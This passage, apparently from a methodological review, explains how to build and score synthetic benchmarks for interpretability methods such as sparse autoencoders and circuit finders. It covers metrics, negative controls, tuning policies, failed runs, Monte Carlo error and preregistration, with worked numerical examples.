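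Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may be harder to interpret because it never trains on the artificial documents. But a harder test is not necessarily more realistic, and nobody has yet shown which training method best imitates a behaviour that arises by accident. They therefore recommend testing each tool on models trained in several ways, with the strength of the behaviour matched across models and reported.

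## Choosing performance measures and checking them against known answers

A benchmark with a planted answer still needs a formula to measure how close a method came to it. The choice of formula can change which method ranks first. On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs score best at reconstruction, while Matryoshka SAEs score best at recovering the planted features. The formula also needs testing, because some widely used scores are high even for partly random SAEs.

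### Measures for sparse autoencoders

In the formulas below, dᵢ is the direction of planted feature i and wⱼ is the direction of latent j, both of length 1. There are N features and L latents.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²),

where ā is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0. The measure favours methods with many active latents or a flexible way of choosing them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, gives a small example. He trained SAEs on a toy network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions, with fewer than two features present at a time on average. An SAE with 13 active latents had a reconstruction error of only 0.0003 but recovered 11% of the features. With 4 active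 latents, the error was 34 times as large, and the SAE recovered all of them.

Nearest-match recovery uses the answer key. For each planted feature, it takes the similarity of the closest latent:

recovery of feature i = the largest value of dᵢ · wⱼ over all latents j.

Researchers report the average similarity between each feature and its closest latent, or the share of features whose similarity is above a threshold such as 0.8. This measure favours wide SAEs because one latent can be the closest match for several features and the measure does not penalise surplus latents. Even random latents score above zero. In the synthetic experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, which had 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, a feature's best match among random latents would have a similarity of about 0.35.

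The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the direction measure in SynthSAEBench, prevents a latent from counting twice. It uses the one-to-one pairing of latents and features with the highest total similarity:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ |dᵢ · wⱼ|, summed over the pairs.

Despite its name, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is an average of cosine similarities. Like nearest-match recovery, it does not depend on when the latents fire, so it can favour SAEs with too many active latents. When Chanin raised the L0 of SAEs on this benchmark from 15 to 45 in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, their MCC stayed level or rose slightly, while most SAE designs became worse at detecting features.

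Uniqueness measures duplication among the latents:

uniqueness = (number of different features that are the best match of some latent) / L.

Uniqueness does not depend on how close the matches are, so a method that has learned nothing can still score highly. If 4,096 latents point in random directions, each is about equally likely to land nearest to any of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features, so most will match different features. Their expected uniqueness is 4 × (1 − e^(−0.25)), or about 0.88.

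The remaining measures treat each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature:

precision = share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present

recall = share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision favours SAEs with few active latents, and recall favours those with many. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute because most features are rare. A latent that never fires is 99.95% accurate for a feature present on 0.05% of inputs. The labelled classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained had an average accuracy of 0.9998 but an average F1 of 0.974.

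SynthSAEBench averages F1 over latents, not features, so an SAE with 4,096 copies of one perfect latent would have an F1 of 1. Its uniqueness would be 1/4,096, which is a good reason to report the two together.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two planted features at right angles, each present on 10% of inputs, independently of the other and always with strength 1. An SAE has one latent that points halfway between them and another, at right angles to both, that never fires. The halfway latent has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each feature. It fires whenever either feature is present, which is on 19% of inputs, and its activation gives the best possible reconstruction along its direction.

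| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 − 0.09/0.18 | 0.50 |
| Nearest-match recovery, average | (0.71 + 0.71) / 2 | 0.71 |
| MCC | (0.71 + 0) / 2 | 0.35 |
| Features recovered at a threshold of 0.8 | 0.71 is below 0.8 for both | 0 of 2 |
| Precision of the halfway latent | 0.10/0.19 | 0.53 |
| Recall of the halfway latent | 0.10/0.10 | 1 |
| F1, average over latents | (0.69 + 0) / 2 | 0.34 |

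A paper could therefore report the same SAE as scoring 0.71 or as recovering no features. With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8, both features would count as recovered. If the two features always occurred together, the halfway latent would reconstruct every activation perfectly, so explained variance would rise to 1, but none of the direction scores would change.

A latent with the right direction can fail as a detector for reasons other than absorption. Bal checked whether latents that matched a feature with a similarity of at least 0.90 ever fired when that feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of 22 never did, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one, and some of the silent latents had a similarity of almost exactly 1.

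One cause is that MCC and similar measures ignore the sign of the similarity. If a network stores two features in opposite directions, a latent for one of them counts as a perfect match for the other, even though it never fires for it. Keeping the sign fixes this, but it does not help when a latent points the right way and stays inactive because the SAE keeps only the strongest latents active. A benchmark for detectors must therefore also measure firing.

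### The area under the curve for circuits

InterpBench and MIB score circuits by AUROC. Suppose that the planted circuit has m connections, that n connections lie outside it, and that the method gives each connection a score s. Then

AUROC = (1 / mn) × (number of pairs in which s(inside) > s(outside)),

where each pair consists of one connection inside the circuit and one outside it, and ties count as half.

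AUROC can hide serious errors when the circuit is small. Suppose a circuit has 10 of a network's 1,000 connections, and a method ranks 20 wrong connections first and the 10 correct ones just below them. Each correct connection ranks above 970 of the 990 wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.98. Yet a user who keeps the top 20 connections gets none of the circuit's connections.

AUROC also favours methods that give every connection a graded score. Suppose another method returns only a list of 8 connections, all of them correct. The 2 circuit connections it missed tie with the 990 connections outside the circuit, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, lower than the AUROC of the method whose top 20 were all wrong. Precision and recall at the size of the planted circuit would reverse the order. The method that returns a list would score 1 and 0.8 if the user keeps only its 8 connections, and the other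 method would score 0 on both. If a method returns only a list, a builder can also run it at several thresholds to get a graded ranking.

### Testing a measure with an oracle and negative controls

On real language models, researchers need substitutes for MCC and F1. SAEBench collects several:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept, such as "this text is in French", on only the few latents that are most informative about it. The score is the classifier's accuracy.
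- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. The researcher removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. The researcher removes the latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the average damage to the others.
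- Automated interpretation asks a language model to describe what makes a latent fire, and a second model to predict its firing from the description.
- RAVEL changes latents to edit one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

A planted benchmark can test these substitutes with an oracle and negative controls. It can also show whether the substitutes rank SAEs of intermediate quality in roughly the order of their true quality.

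*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* carries out these tests on SynthSAEBench. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, five designs at seven L0 values each. The oracle's decoder holds the true directions of the 4,096 most common features, and its encoder returns their true strengths, so its MCC and F1 are 1 by construction. Two of the three negative controls have random weights, and one of these has its threshold adjusted so that about 25 latents fire at a time. The third is a trained SAE with a shuffled decoder, so each latent fires as before but has another latent's direction.

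Chanin then built artificial versions of the tasks. A sparse-probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether a certain combination of features is. For TPP he used groups of four sibling features, and for SCR, pairs of features from different trees. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so he could not test them this way.

The table gives the rank correlation between each substitute and the true quality of the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

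| Measure | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 (usual setting) | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 (usual setting) | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| SCR | 10 (usual setting) | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 (usual setting) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
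| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing did best, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This test therefore cannot help a researcher choose between good SAEs.

At its usual setting, TPP was unrelated to how well SAEs recovered directions, and SAEs that detected features better tended to score lower on it. Chanin also ran TPP on rare features that SAEs of this width are not expected to learn. For these features, TPP's correlation with MCC should have been near zero, but it was +0.42, higher than for the features the SAEs should have learned. He suspects that TPP partly reflects how features mix within latents.

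SCR would have passed if Chanin had checked only its correlation with MCC at the usual setting. But the oracle, a perfect SAE, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A measure can rank imperfect SAEs roughly correctly and still penalize a perfect one. Designers who optimized for such a measure would eventually move away from the right answer.

Chanin counts a substitute as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1, which is a lenient standard. He also co-wrote both benchmarks in the comparison, SAEBench and SynthSAEBench. Bias in favour of SAEBench would be unlikely to produce his criticism of it, but his verdict depends on the settings of his own generator. When he repeated the test on three variants of the generator, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these figures are rough.

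Another check, which needs no planted features, is to score SAEs repeatedly during training. Chanin did this with four SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. When he removed 50 or more latents, the TPP score fell during training for all four. At the usual setting, the SCR score fell for two of them. These declines are a warning sign, but weaker evidence than the oracle's low score, because an SAE can improve its reconstruction during training without finding better features.

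### The same controls on a real model

Negative controls also work on real models, where the right answer is unknown, because the researcher still knows that a random SAE has learned nothing. Chanin applied two of his controls to a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Same SAE with shuffled decoder | Random weights, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
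| Sparse probing, newer version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder makes nearly every direction wrong, but it does not affect sparse probing or automated interpretation, because both depend only on when latents fire. Even so, sparse probing tracked MCC, which measures only directions, in the synthetic results, probably because ordinary training improves firing and directions together. The correlation might not hold for a new design that improves one without the other.

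Passing one check is a poor reason to skip the others, because a measure can pass one and fail another. Sparse probing did well in the synthetic test but does not respond to a shuffled decoder, while SCR and TPP had the opposite results.

The random SAE is also a more useful baseline than guessing. In sparse probing, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5, the random SAE reaches 0.744, and the trained SAE reaches 0.858. The random SAE therefore achieves about two thirds of the trained SAE's gain over guessing.

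### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues made harder controls by training SAEs with some parts held at random values. They used three kinds:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only when each latent fires and how strongly.
- The frozen encoder has random weights that largely determine which inputs make a latent fire. Training adjusts the thresholds and the directions.
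- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, and each may move only as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

If a measure reflects how well an SAE has learned the model's features, fully trained SAEs should beat these controls by a wide margin. The table shows results for the BatchTopK design on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs with about 160 latents active.

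| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of an SAE explains much of the sparse-probing result. With more than 70,000 latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

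The paper's summary says that the controls "match" fully trained SAEs, but it picks the best control separately for each measure, and no single control did well on all of them. The frozen decoder came close in sparse probing but fell far behind on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two language models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in sparse probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. So the measures do contain some information about training, though less than their users had assumed.

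The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder can also learn freely. Some of the method's success may therefore come from partly learned features. Korznikov and colleagues correctly argue that a nearly fixed random direction has practically no chance of aligning closely with a particular feature, but it could still align partially. Their stricter version is more convincing because the RAVEL score was still 0.681 with the limit at 0.95, where a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 to a feature at right angles to its starting point.

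### Randomly initialized transformers

Freezing parts of an SAE tests whether a score depends on what the SAE has learned, but not whether it depends on what the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the latter in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment at the input. Another randomized the embeddings too, and a third used the weights the model had before training.

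As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each embedding, so the same word had a different representation each time it appeared. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge in which passages the marked text was what made a latent fire.

The scores for trained and random transformers were similar, and both were far from the noise control. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so a high score alone does not show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

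The latents in random transformers were not meaningless, however. Many fired on a single word, such as "papers" or "tasks", which is easy to describe correctly. Text already has this structure before it enters the network, and random layers can preserve it. Suppose that the input is a sum of a few feature directions, a = Σ cᵢdᵢ. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

W a = Σ cᵢ (W dᵢ),

which is a sum of the same number of directions with the same strengths. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make data look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more.

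To separate the trained models from the random ones, they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on word t. A latent that fires on only one word has an entropy of 0. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties, and stayed lower in random ones.

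Entropy alone would fail as a quality score because it was consistently high for the noise control. Latents that fired on many different words and still fitted their descriptions were a useful sign, because only trained models had them.

Both sets of experiments show that high scores on these measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has recovered a model's features. They do not show that SAEs learn nothing. Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim this, and they found more complex features in the trained models. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. If a trained SAE and a control get similar scores, the SAE may have learned little, or the measure may be unable to detect what it learned. These two explanations are hard to tell apart on a real model, but on planted data the builder can look at the features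 directly.

### Rules for the plan

The plan should name one primary measure, chosen to fit the estimand, before anyone runs the methods. If users want latents that detect concepts, F1 is a sensible choice. If they want directions for steering a model, MCC with the sign kept is better. The plan should also fix details that can change a result, such as the similarity threshold and whether the average runs over latents or features. Nießl and colleagues produced 288 rankings from one benchmark, which shows how much freedom researchers have when the plan leaves such choices open.

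The report should still include the other measures, each alongside the scores of the oracle and the negative controls. A score of 0.74 is less impressive when random weights also reach 0.74. For real models, where there is no oracle, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three controls with the same data and settings as the new method, then comparing the new method with the controls on each measure separately. Averaging the measures would hide differences like the one they found between sparse probing and RAVEL.

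No method should win solely on the quantity it is trained to optimize. SAEs minimize reconstruction error, so explained variance mostly shows whether training worked. The same applies to a circuit-finding method that searches for connections whose removal changes the output least and is then scored on how little the output changed. Such a score is worth reporting as a check on the optimization, alongside a measure that compares the result with the planted answer.

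## Choosing competitors, tuning them and counting repetitions

A score means little by itself, even on a well-chosen measure. Whether an F1 of 0.80 is good depends on what other methods achieve on the same data, how carefully the researchers set up those methods, and how much the score would change if the researchers repeated the study.

### Which methods to include

If a study aims to find the best method, Morris and colleagues advise reviewing the literature and including the serious contenders. Researchers can leave out a method that earlier work has shown to be flawed, unless many people still use it. It also helps to include a method whose behaviour is already known, because a surprising result from it may reveal a bug.

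The most important competitor is the strongest existing method that resembles the new one. In the AINET example, leaving the elastic net out of the comparison made a useless idea look valuable. Anyone proposing a variant of the Matryoshka SAE should therefore compare it with the existing Matryoshka SAE as well as the standard design.

A simple baseline shows whether the task needs a sophisticated method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to detect concepts in a language model's activations under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but combinations of methods that included SAEs did not consistently beat combinations of simple methods alone. SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations until the researchers got similar results without them. Comparing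 SAE designs only with one another could not have revealed either result.

A third useful competitor is a supervised reference, a method that learns from the true labels. On SynthSAEBench, this was logistic regression, which reached an F1 of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 thresholds for each classifier on labelled data and kept the one with the highest F1, but they counted an SAE latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero. Suppose a feature is present on 100 inputs, and its latent fires strongly on all of them and weakly on 50 others. The latent has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80. A higher threshold would remove the 50 false alarms and raise the F1 to 1 without any change to the SAE. A benchmark could report SAE scores both with and without tuned thresholds.

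Unlike the oracle, the supervised reference is not a ceiling, because a more flexible method could beat a linear classifier.

### What counts as one method

Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2026), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, point out that "method" can mean a general procedure, a program that implements it, or that program with particular settings. They recommend recording at least the method and its version, but think no single definition suits every benchmark.

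How a benchmark defines a competitor can affect which method wins, because a method entered with several settings has more chances to win by luck than one entered with a single setting.

A benchmark can define a method as a procedure, a version of the code and a written rule for choosing the settings. The rule might be "use the defaults" or "try these 20 settings and keep the one that does best on validation data". With the second rule, all 20 attempts count as one entry, and readers know how many there were.

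By this definition, SynthSAEBench tested two versions of the Matryoshka SAE. The original version revives inactive latents by training them to reduce the error of the full SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's version trains inactive latents near the start of the order to reduce the larger error that remains when only the early latents are used. Their version did better, especially at low L0. The paper reports results for both, so readers can see how much of the design's success depends on the change.

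### Three tuning policies

Bartoš and colleagues quote the statistician Bradley Efron's warning that researchers can easily put less effort into "the dull old standard" than into "the exciting new challenger". A benchmark builder can guard against this by choosing a tuning policy in advance.

| Policy | What it favours | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings for every method | Methods whose defaults came from similar data, and methods that are insensitive to their settings | What does a user get without tuning? |
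| An equal search budget for every method | Methods with few settings to tune | What does a user get with limited time for tuning? |
| Settings chosen by each method's own authors | Methods whose authors are available and willing to put in the work | How well does the method perform in expert hands? |

Giving every method the same tuning budget can still favour some methods over others. If each method gets 20 trials, a method with two settings and four possible values for each can try all 16 combinations, but a method with four such settings can try only 8% of its 256. Equal numbers of trials also favour slow methods, because each trial gives them more computing time, while equal computing time favours fast ones.

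The search also needs a score to optimize. Computing MCC or F1 on the planted features requires the ground truth, which nobody has for a real model. Explained variance can be computed without it, but optimizing it may select settings that reconstruct well without recovering the features. Tuning on some generators and testing on others avoids both problems, and it matches what a user would do when adopting settings that worked on artificial data.

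SynthSAEBench mixes these policies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained all five designs with the same optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of samples. But they adjusted some JumpReLU settings to work better on the artificial data, and they improved the training of the Matryoshka SAE. They disclose these changes but not how many settings they tried for each design, so readers can't tell how much the tuning contributed to the ranking.

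For a ranking meant to guide users, giving every method the same search budget for tuning is a reasonable main policy. Also reporting results with default settings shows how much each method depends on tuning. The benchmark builder can also invite every method's authors to suggest settings, with the same deadline and number of attempts, to reduce the risk that a method scores badly because it was used inexpertly.

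### Help that practice does not offer

Morris and colleagues warn researchers to distinguish what they know only because they created the data, such as the true L0, from the information available to the method.

Researchers can set the L0 of a BatchTopK SAE directly. For standard and JumpReLU SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote an automatic controller that raises the sparsity penalty during training when too many latents fire and lowers it when too few do. This is useful for comparing designs at the same L0, but using the true L0 as the target gives every method information that a user with a real model wouldn't have.

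This help also benefits some methods more than others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the F1 score of the Matryoshka SAE peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30, while the scores of the other four designs fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45. This explains why the Matryoshka SAE's lead over BatchTopK was larger at the "correct" L0 of 25 than at 20.

Besides testing a range of L0 values, a benchmark can require each method to include a rule for choosing L0 without access to the ground truth, and score the method at the value the rule chooses. The same applies to other hidden settings, such as the number of planted features or the size of each level in a hierarchy.

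### Failed runs

Some runs produce no usable result because training diverges, a program crashes or a search exceeds its time limit. *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies* (Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues, 2024) observes that most published comparisons do not mention such failures, even though their code often contains instructions for dealing with them. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 482 simulation studies. Only 111 mentioned the issue, and only 67 explained how they had handled it or reported that no failures occurred.

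The most common approach was to drop the failed result and keep the other methods' results. This favours the method that failed, because methods often fail on the hardest data. Suppose method A gets an F1 of 0.85 in eight runs but fails in two, scoring 0.10, while method B gets 0.80 in all ten. A's average is 0.70 with the failed runs and 0.85 without them, so dropping them moves A from behind B to ahead of it.

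Dropping a repetition for every method whenever one of them fails can also mislead. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed a study of seven methods for meta-analysis, some of which can fail when too few of the pooled studies are statistically significant. In one condition with no true effect, a basic method that never failed wrongly reported an effect in about 2% of repetitions. When the researchers kept only the 21% of repetitions in which all seven methods worked, this error rate rose to about 7%. Chance had produced more significant studies in the remaining datasets, which made a false positive more likely.

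How a simulation study handles failed runs can influence practice for decades. A 1996 study led many medical researchers to require ten events per variable for logistic regression. Pawel and colleagues cite later work showing that the 1996 findings depended on how the original study treated runs that did not converge.

Wünsch and colleagues argue that dropping failures or filling in a substitute score is usually inappropriate. They recommend a fallback that imitates what a real user would do. If a user would notice that training had collapsed and start again, the benchmark can do the same and count the extra computing time. In the example above, A would then score 0.85 and need an average of 1.25 runs per result. But if nobody could notice the collapse without knowing the ground truth, the collapsed runs must stay in the average.

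A failed method can also return output that looks normal. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examined a benchmark for finding faults in software made of many small services. One method broke when software it relied on changed. It returned the columns of the input file in their original order, and the benchmark scored this list like any other. A separate error had duplicated a column in some of the data. The broken method beat a working one by 0.184 on the original files, but trailed it by 0.056 after the researchers removed the duplicate column. Testing whether a method's ranking matches the order of its input revealed both errors, and circuit benchmarks could use the same check.

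### Dead latents

A dead latent, one that never fires, is a partial failure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found more dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs, and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, at an L0 of 15. Their standard and Matching Pursuit SAEs had none.

An average F1 that excludes dead latents favors SAE designs that waste latents. Suppose a quarter of one SAE's latents are dead and the rest average 0.90, while all of a second SAE's latents fire and average 0.80. Over all latents, the first SAE averages 0.68 and ranks below the second, but counting only active latents would reverse the order. The precision of a latent that never fires is undefined, so the plan should state that its F1 counts as zero. The report should also give the number of dead latents and the number of samples used to look for them, because some latents that appear dead fire very rarely.

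Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the Matryoshka SAE's weaker results at low L0 to dead latents rather than to a basic flaw in the design. This explanation is useful to someone trying to improve the SAE, but a user who trains the current version still gets the dead latents.

### Four sources of chance

Repeating a study means redrawing something at random, and what the researcher redraws determines which claim the repetitions support.

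| Source of chance | What to redraw | Claim that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| The generator | The planted directions, frequencies and trees, or the planted program | The method is better on data of this kind |
| Training of the studied network | The network's starting weights and the order of its training data | The method is better on networks trained this way |
| The method | The SAE's starting weights and training sample | The design is better, not just one trained copy |
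| The evaluation | The test inputs, the latents examined and any classifiers trained for scoring | One trained SAE scores higher than another |

Suppose a researcher draws g generators, trains n networks on each, runs the method m times on each network and evaluates every result e times. If the four sources have variances G, N, M and E, the variance of the average score is

G/g + N/(gn) + M/(gnm) + E/(gnme).

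More evaluations reduce only the last term. Synthetic activations involve no studied network, so the term with N disappears and n is 1.

For example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 between generators, 0.01 between training runs of an SAE and 0.005 between evaluations, and a researcher has enough compute for 25 training runs with one evaluation each. Training all 25 on one generator gives a standard error of 0.020 for a claim about this kind of data. Five runs on each of five generators reduce it to 0.009, and one run on each of 25 generators reduces it to 0.005. A researcher who used one generator and treated the 25 runs as independent repetitions would greatly overstate the precision of the result.

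The main SynthSAEBench results each use five training seeds, all with the same planted features. For most designs, retraining an SAE changes its scores too little to see in the paper's graphs, but these runs don't measure how much the scores would change with new planted directions.

### How many repetitions

With n independent repetitions, the Monte Carlo standard error is:

- for an average score, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores;
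- for a success rate p, √(p(1 − p)/n);
- for the average difference between two methods on the same draws, s_d/√n, where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences;
- for the standard deviation s itself, about s/√(2(n − 1)) if the scores are roughly normal.

Of the 100 simulation studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Only four gave any reason for their number of repetitions.

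To choose the number in advance, a researcher sets the standard error to the desired value and solves for n. For the earlier example of 95% coverage and a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, the calculation is

n = 95 × 5 / 0.5² = 1,900.

The same calculation applies to a method that finds the whole planted circuit in about 95% of runs. If the researcher can't predict the success rate, they should plan for the worst case of 50%, which requires 10,000 repetitions. AuditBench used 16 runs for each model and tool, so a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

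Comparisons of average scores often need far fewer repetitions, because every method can run on the same draws. Suppose that the differences in F1 between two SAE designs have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the target standard error is 0.005. Then

n = (0.02 / 0.005)² = 16.

If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.02 across draws, its average over 16 draws has a 95% margin of error of about 0.011. A lead of 0.03 would therefore be clear, but a lead of 0.01 would not. The standard deviation must be estimated from a pilot run, so it is itself uncertain.

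Testing both designs on the same draws takes fewer runs because a difficult draw lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less. If each design's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the correlation between the two designs' scores is 0.92, the differences have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05² × 0.08) = 0.02. With separate draws for each design, it would be 0.071, and the researcher would need 200 draws per design instead of 16 for the same precision. At 20 minutes per training run, the experiment would take about 133 hours instead of 11.

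### How noisy the usual SAE measures are

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin evaluated one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the evaluation seed. The last column below shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be to count as different at the 95% level when each SAE is evaluated once.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
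|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, newer version, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The smallest reliable difference between two scores is about 3.93 times the standard deviation s. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Because s is estimated from only five evaluations, the 95% limit is 2.78 standard deviations instead of the usual 1.96, and 2.78 × √2 = 3.93. For TPP at its usual setting, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

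Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. The paper's formula gives 2.27s for three evaluations and 1.46s for five. The paper reports 1.6s and 1.0s, which are lower than its formula gives.

These thresholds apply to comparisons of two particular SAEs. To compare designs, a researcher must also retrain SAEs of each design. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many partial reconstructions each training step included. He used three training seeds per variant and scored nine snapshots from each run, which gave 108 scores per measure. He divided the variance of each measure among variants, training seeds and snapshots. In simulations with pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 20% in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, so he used 20% as the cut-off.

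Only seven of the 34 measures passed. They were three measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations, the share of latents that are alive, two versions of the newer sparse-probing test, and the main RAVEL score. For the older sparse-probing test with one latent, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the variant for 5%. Someone who trained each variant once and used that test would mostly be ranking seeds, even if they repeated the evaluation many times.

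The count of seven is rough because the cut-off treats all 108 scores as independent, but snapshots from the same training run tend to be high or low together. If each run counts only once, the RAVEL score fails a standard test at the 5% level, because its variation between variants is about 2.9 times what seeds alone would produce and the test requires about 4.1. The two probing measures still pass. A measure may also fail to separate the variants because they are equally good at what it measures.

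More training seeds would help, but they are slow to run on a real model. Each of these SAEs took about three hours to train on one graphics processor, so 16 seeds for each of four variants would take about 190 hours. The same number of runs on SynthSAEBench would take 20 to 30 hours.

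## Separating the people who plant from the people who search

The people who choose a benchmark's generator, competitors and measures may also want one of the methods to win. They can limit the effect of this preference by fixing their choices before they see any results, or by handing some of them to other people. These arrangements range in effort from a document that one researcher can write alone to a benchmark that a whole field maintains.

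### A dated protocol

To preregister a study, researchers put a dated copy of its protocol, or written plan, in a public archive before they begin. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) provides a template, ADEMP-PreReg, which turns the five parts of ADEMP into questions with explanations and example answers. Researchers also state which related simulations they have already run and how they will handle failed runs.

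They can also define in advance what counts as a win. For example, one method might beat another only if its score minus one Monte Carlo standard error is higher than the other's score plus one standard error. By this rule, an F1 of 0.84 beats 0.82 if both standard errors are 0.005, but not if they are 0.02.

Siepe and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from three psychology journals and found many of the gaps that such a template is meant to close. Only 8% justified the number of repetitions, and 19% reported whether the methods had converged. The articles omitted the estimand or left it unclear in 20% of cases.

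Writing a protocol can also improve the design. When Sauer and colleagues planned how to tune a clinical trial that tests one treatment in several groups of patients, they first took scenarios with 15 to 24 patients per group from earlier methods papers. Reviews of real trials reported median group sizes of 38 to 93, so the team added four sets of scenarios modelled on completed trials.

A protocol makes later changes visible. The inventors of AINET, the made-up prediction method, had registered their original generator, so readers can see how the story changed. But preregistration requires more planning and leaves researchers less freedom. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) concedes that researchers may have to report an analysis they later consider inferior, but notes that they can depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change. According to *Reproducibility*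 (2025), researchers who preregister report more stress and longer projects but still recommend the practice. The same paper notes that AI conferences and journals do not require it.

Some interpretability researchers register their plans before running experiments. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) studies steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The paper registered a plan before every experiment that cost money, including what to conclude from a null or unfavourable result. The researchers would have preferred not to reach two of its registered verdicts.

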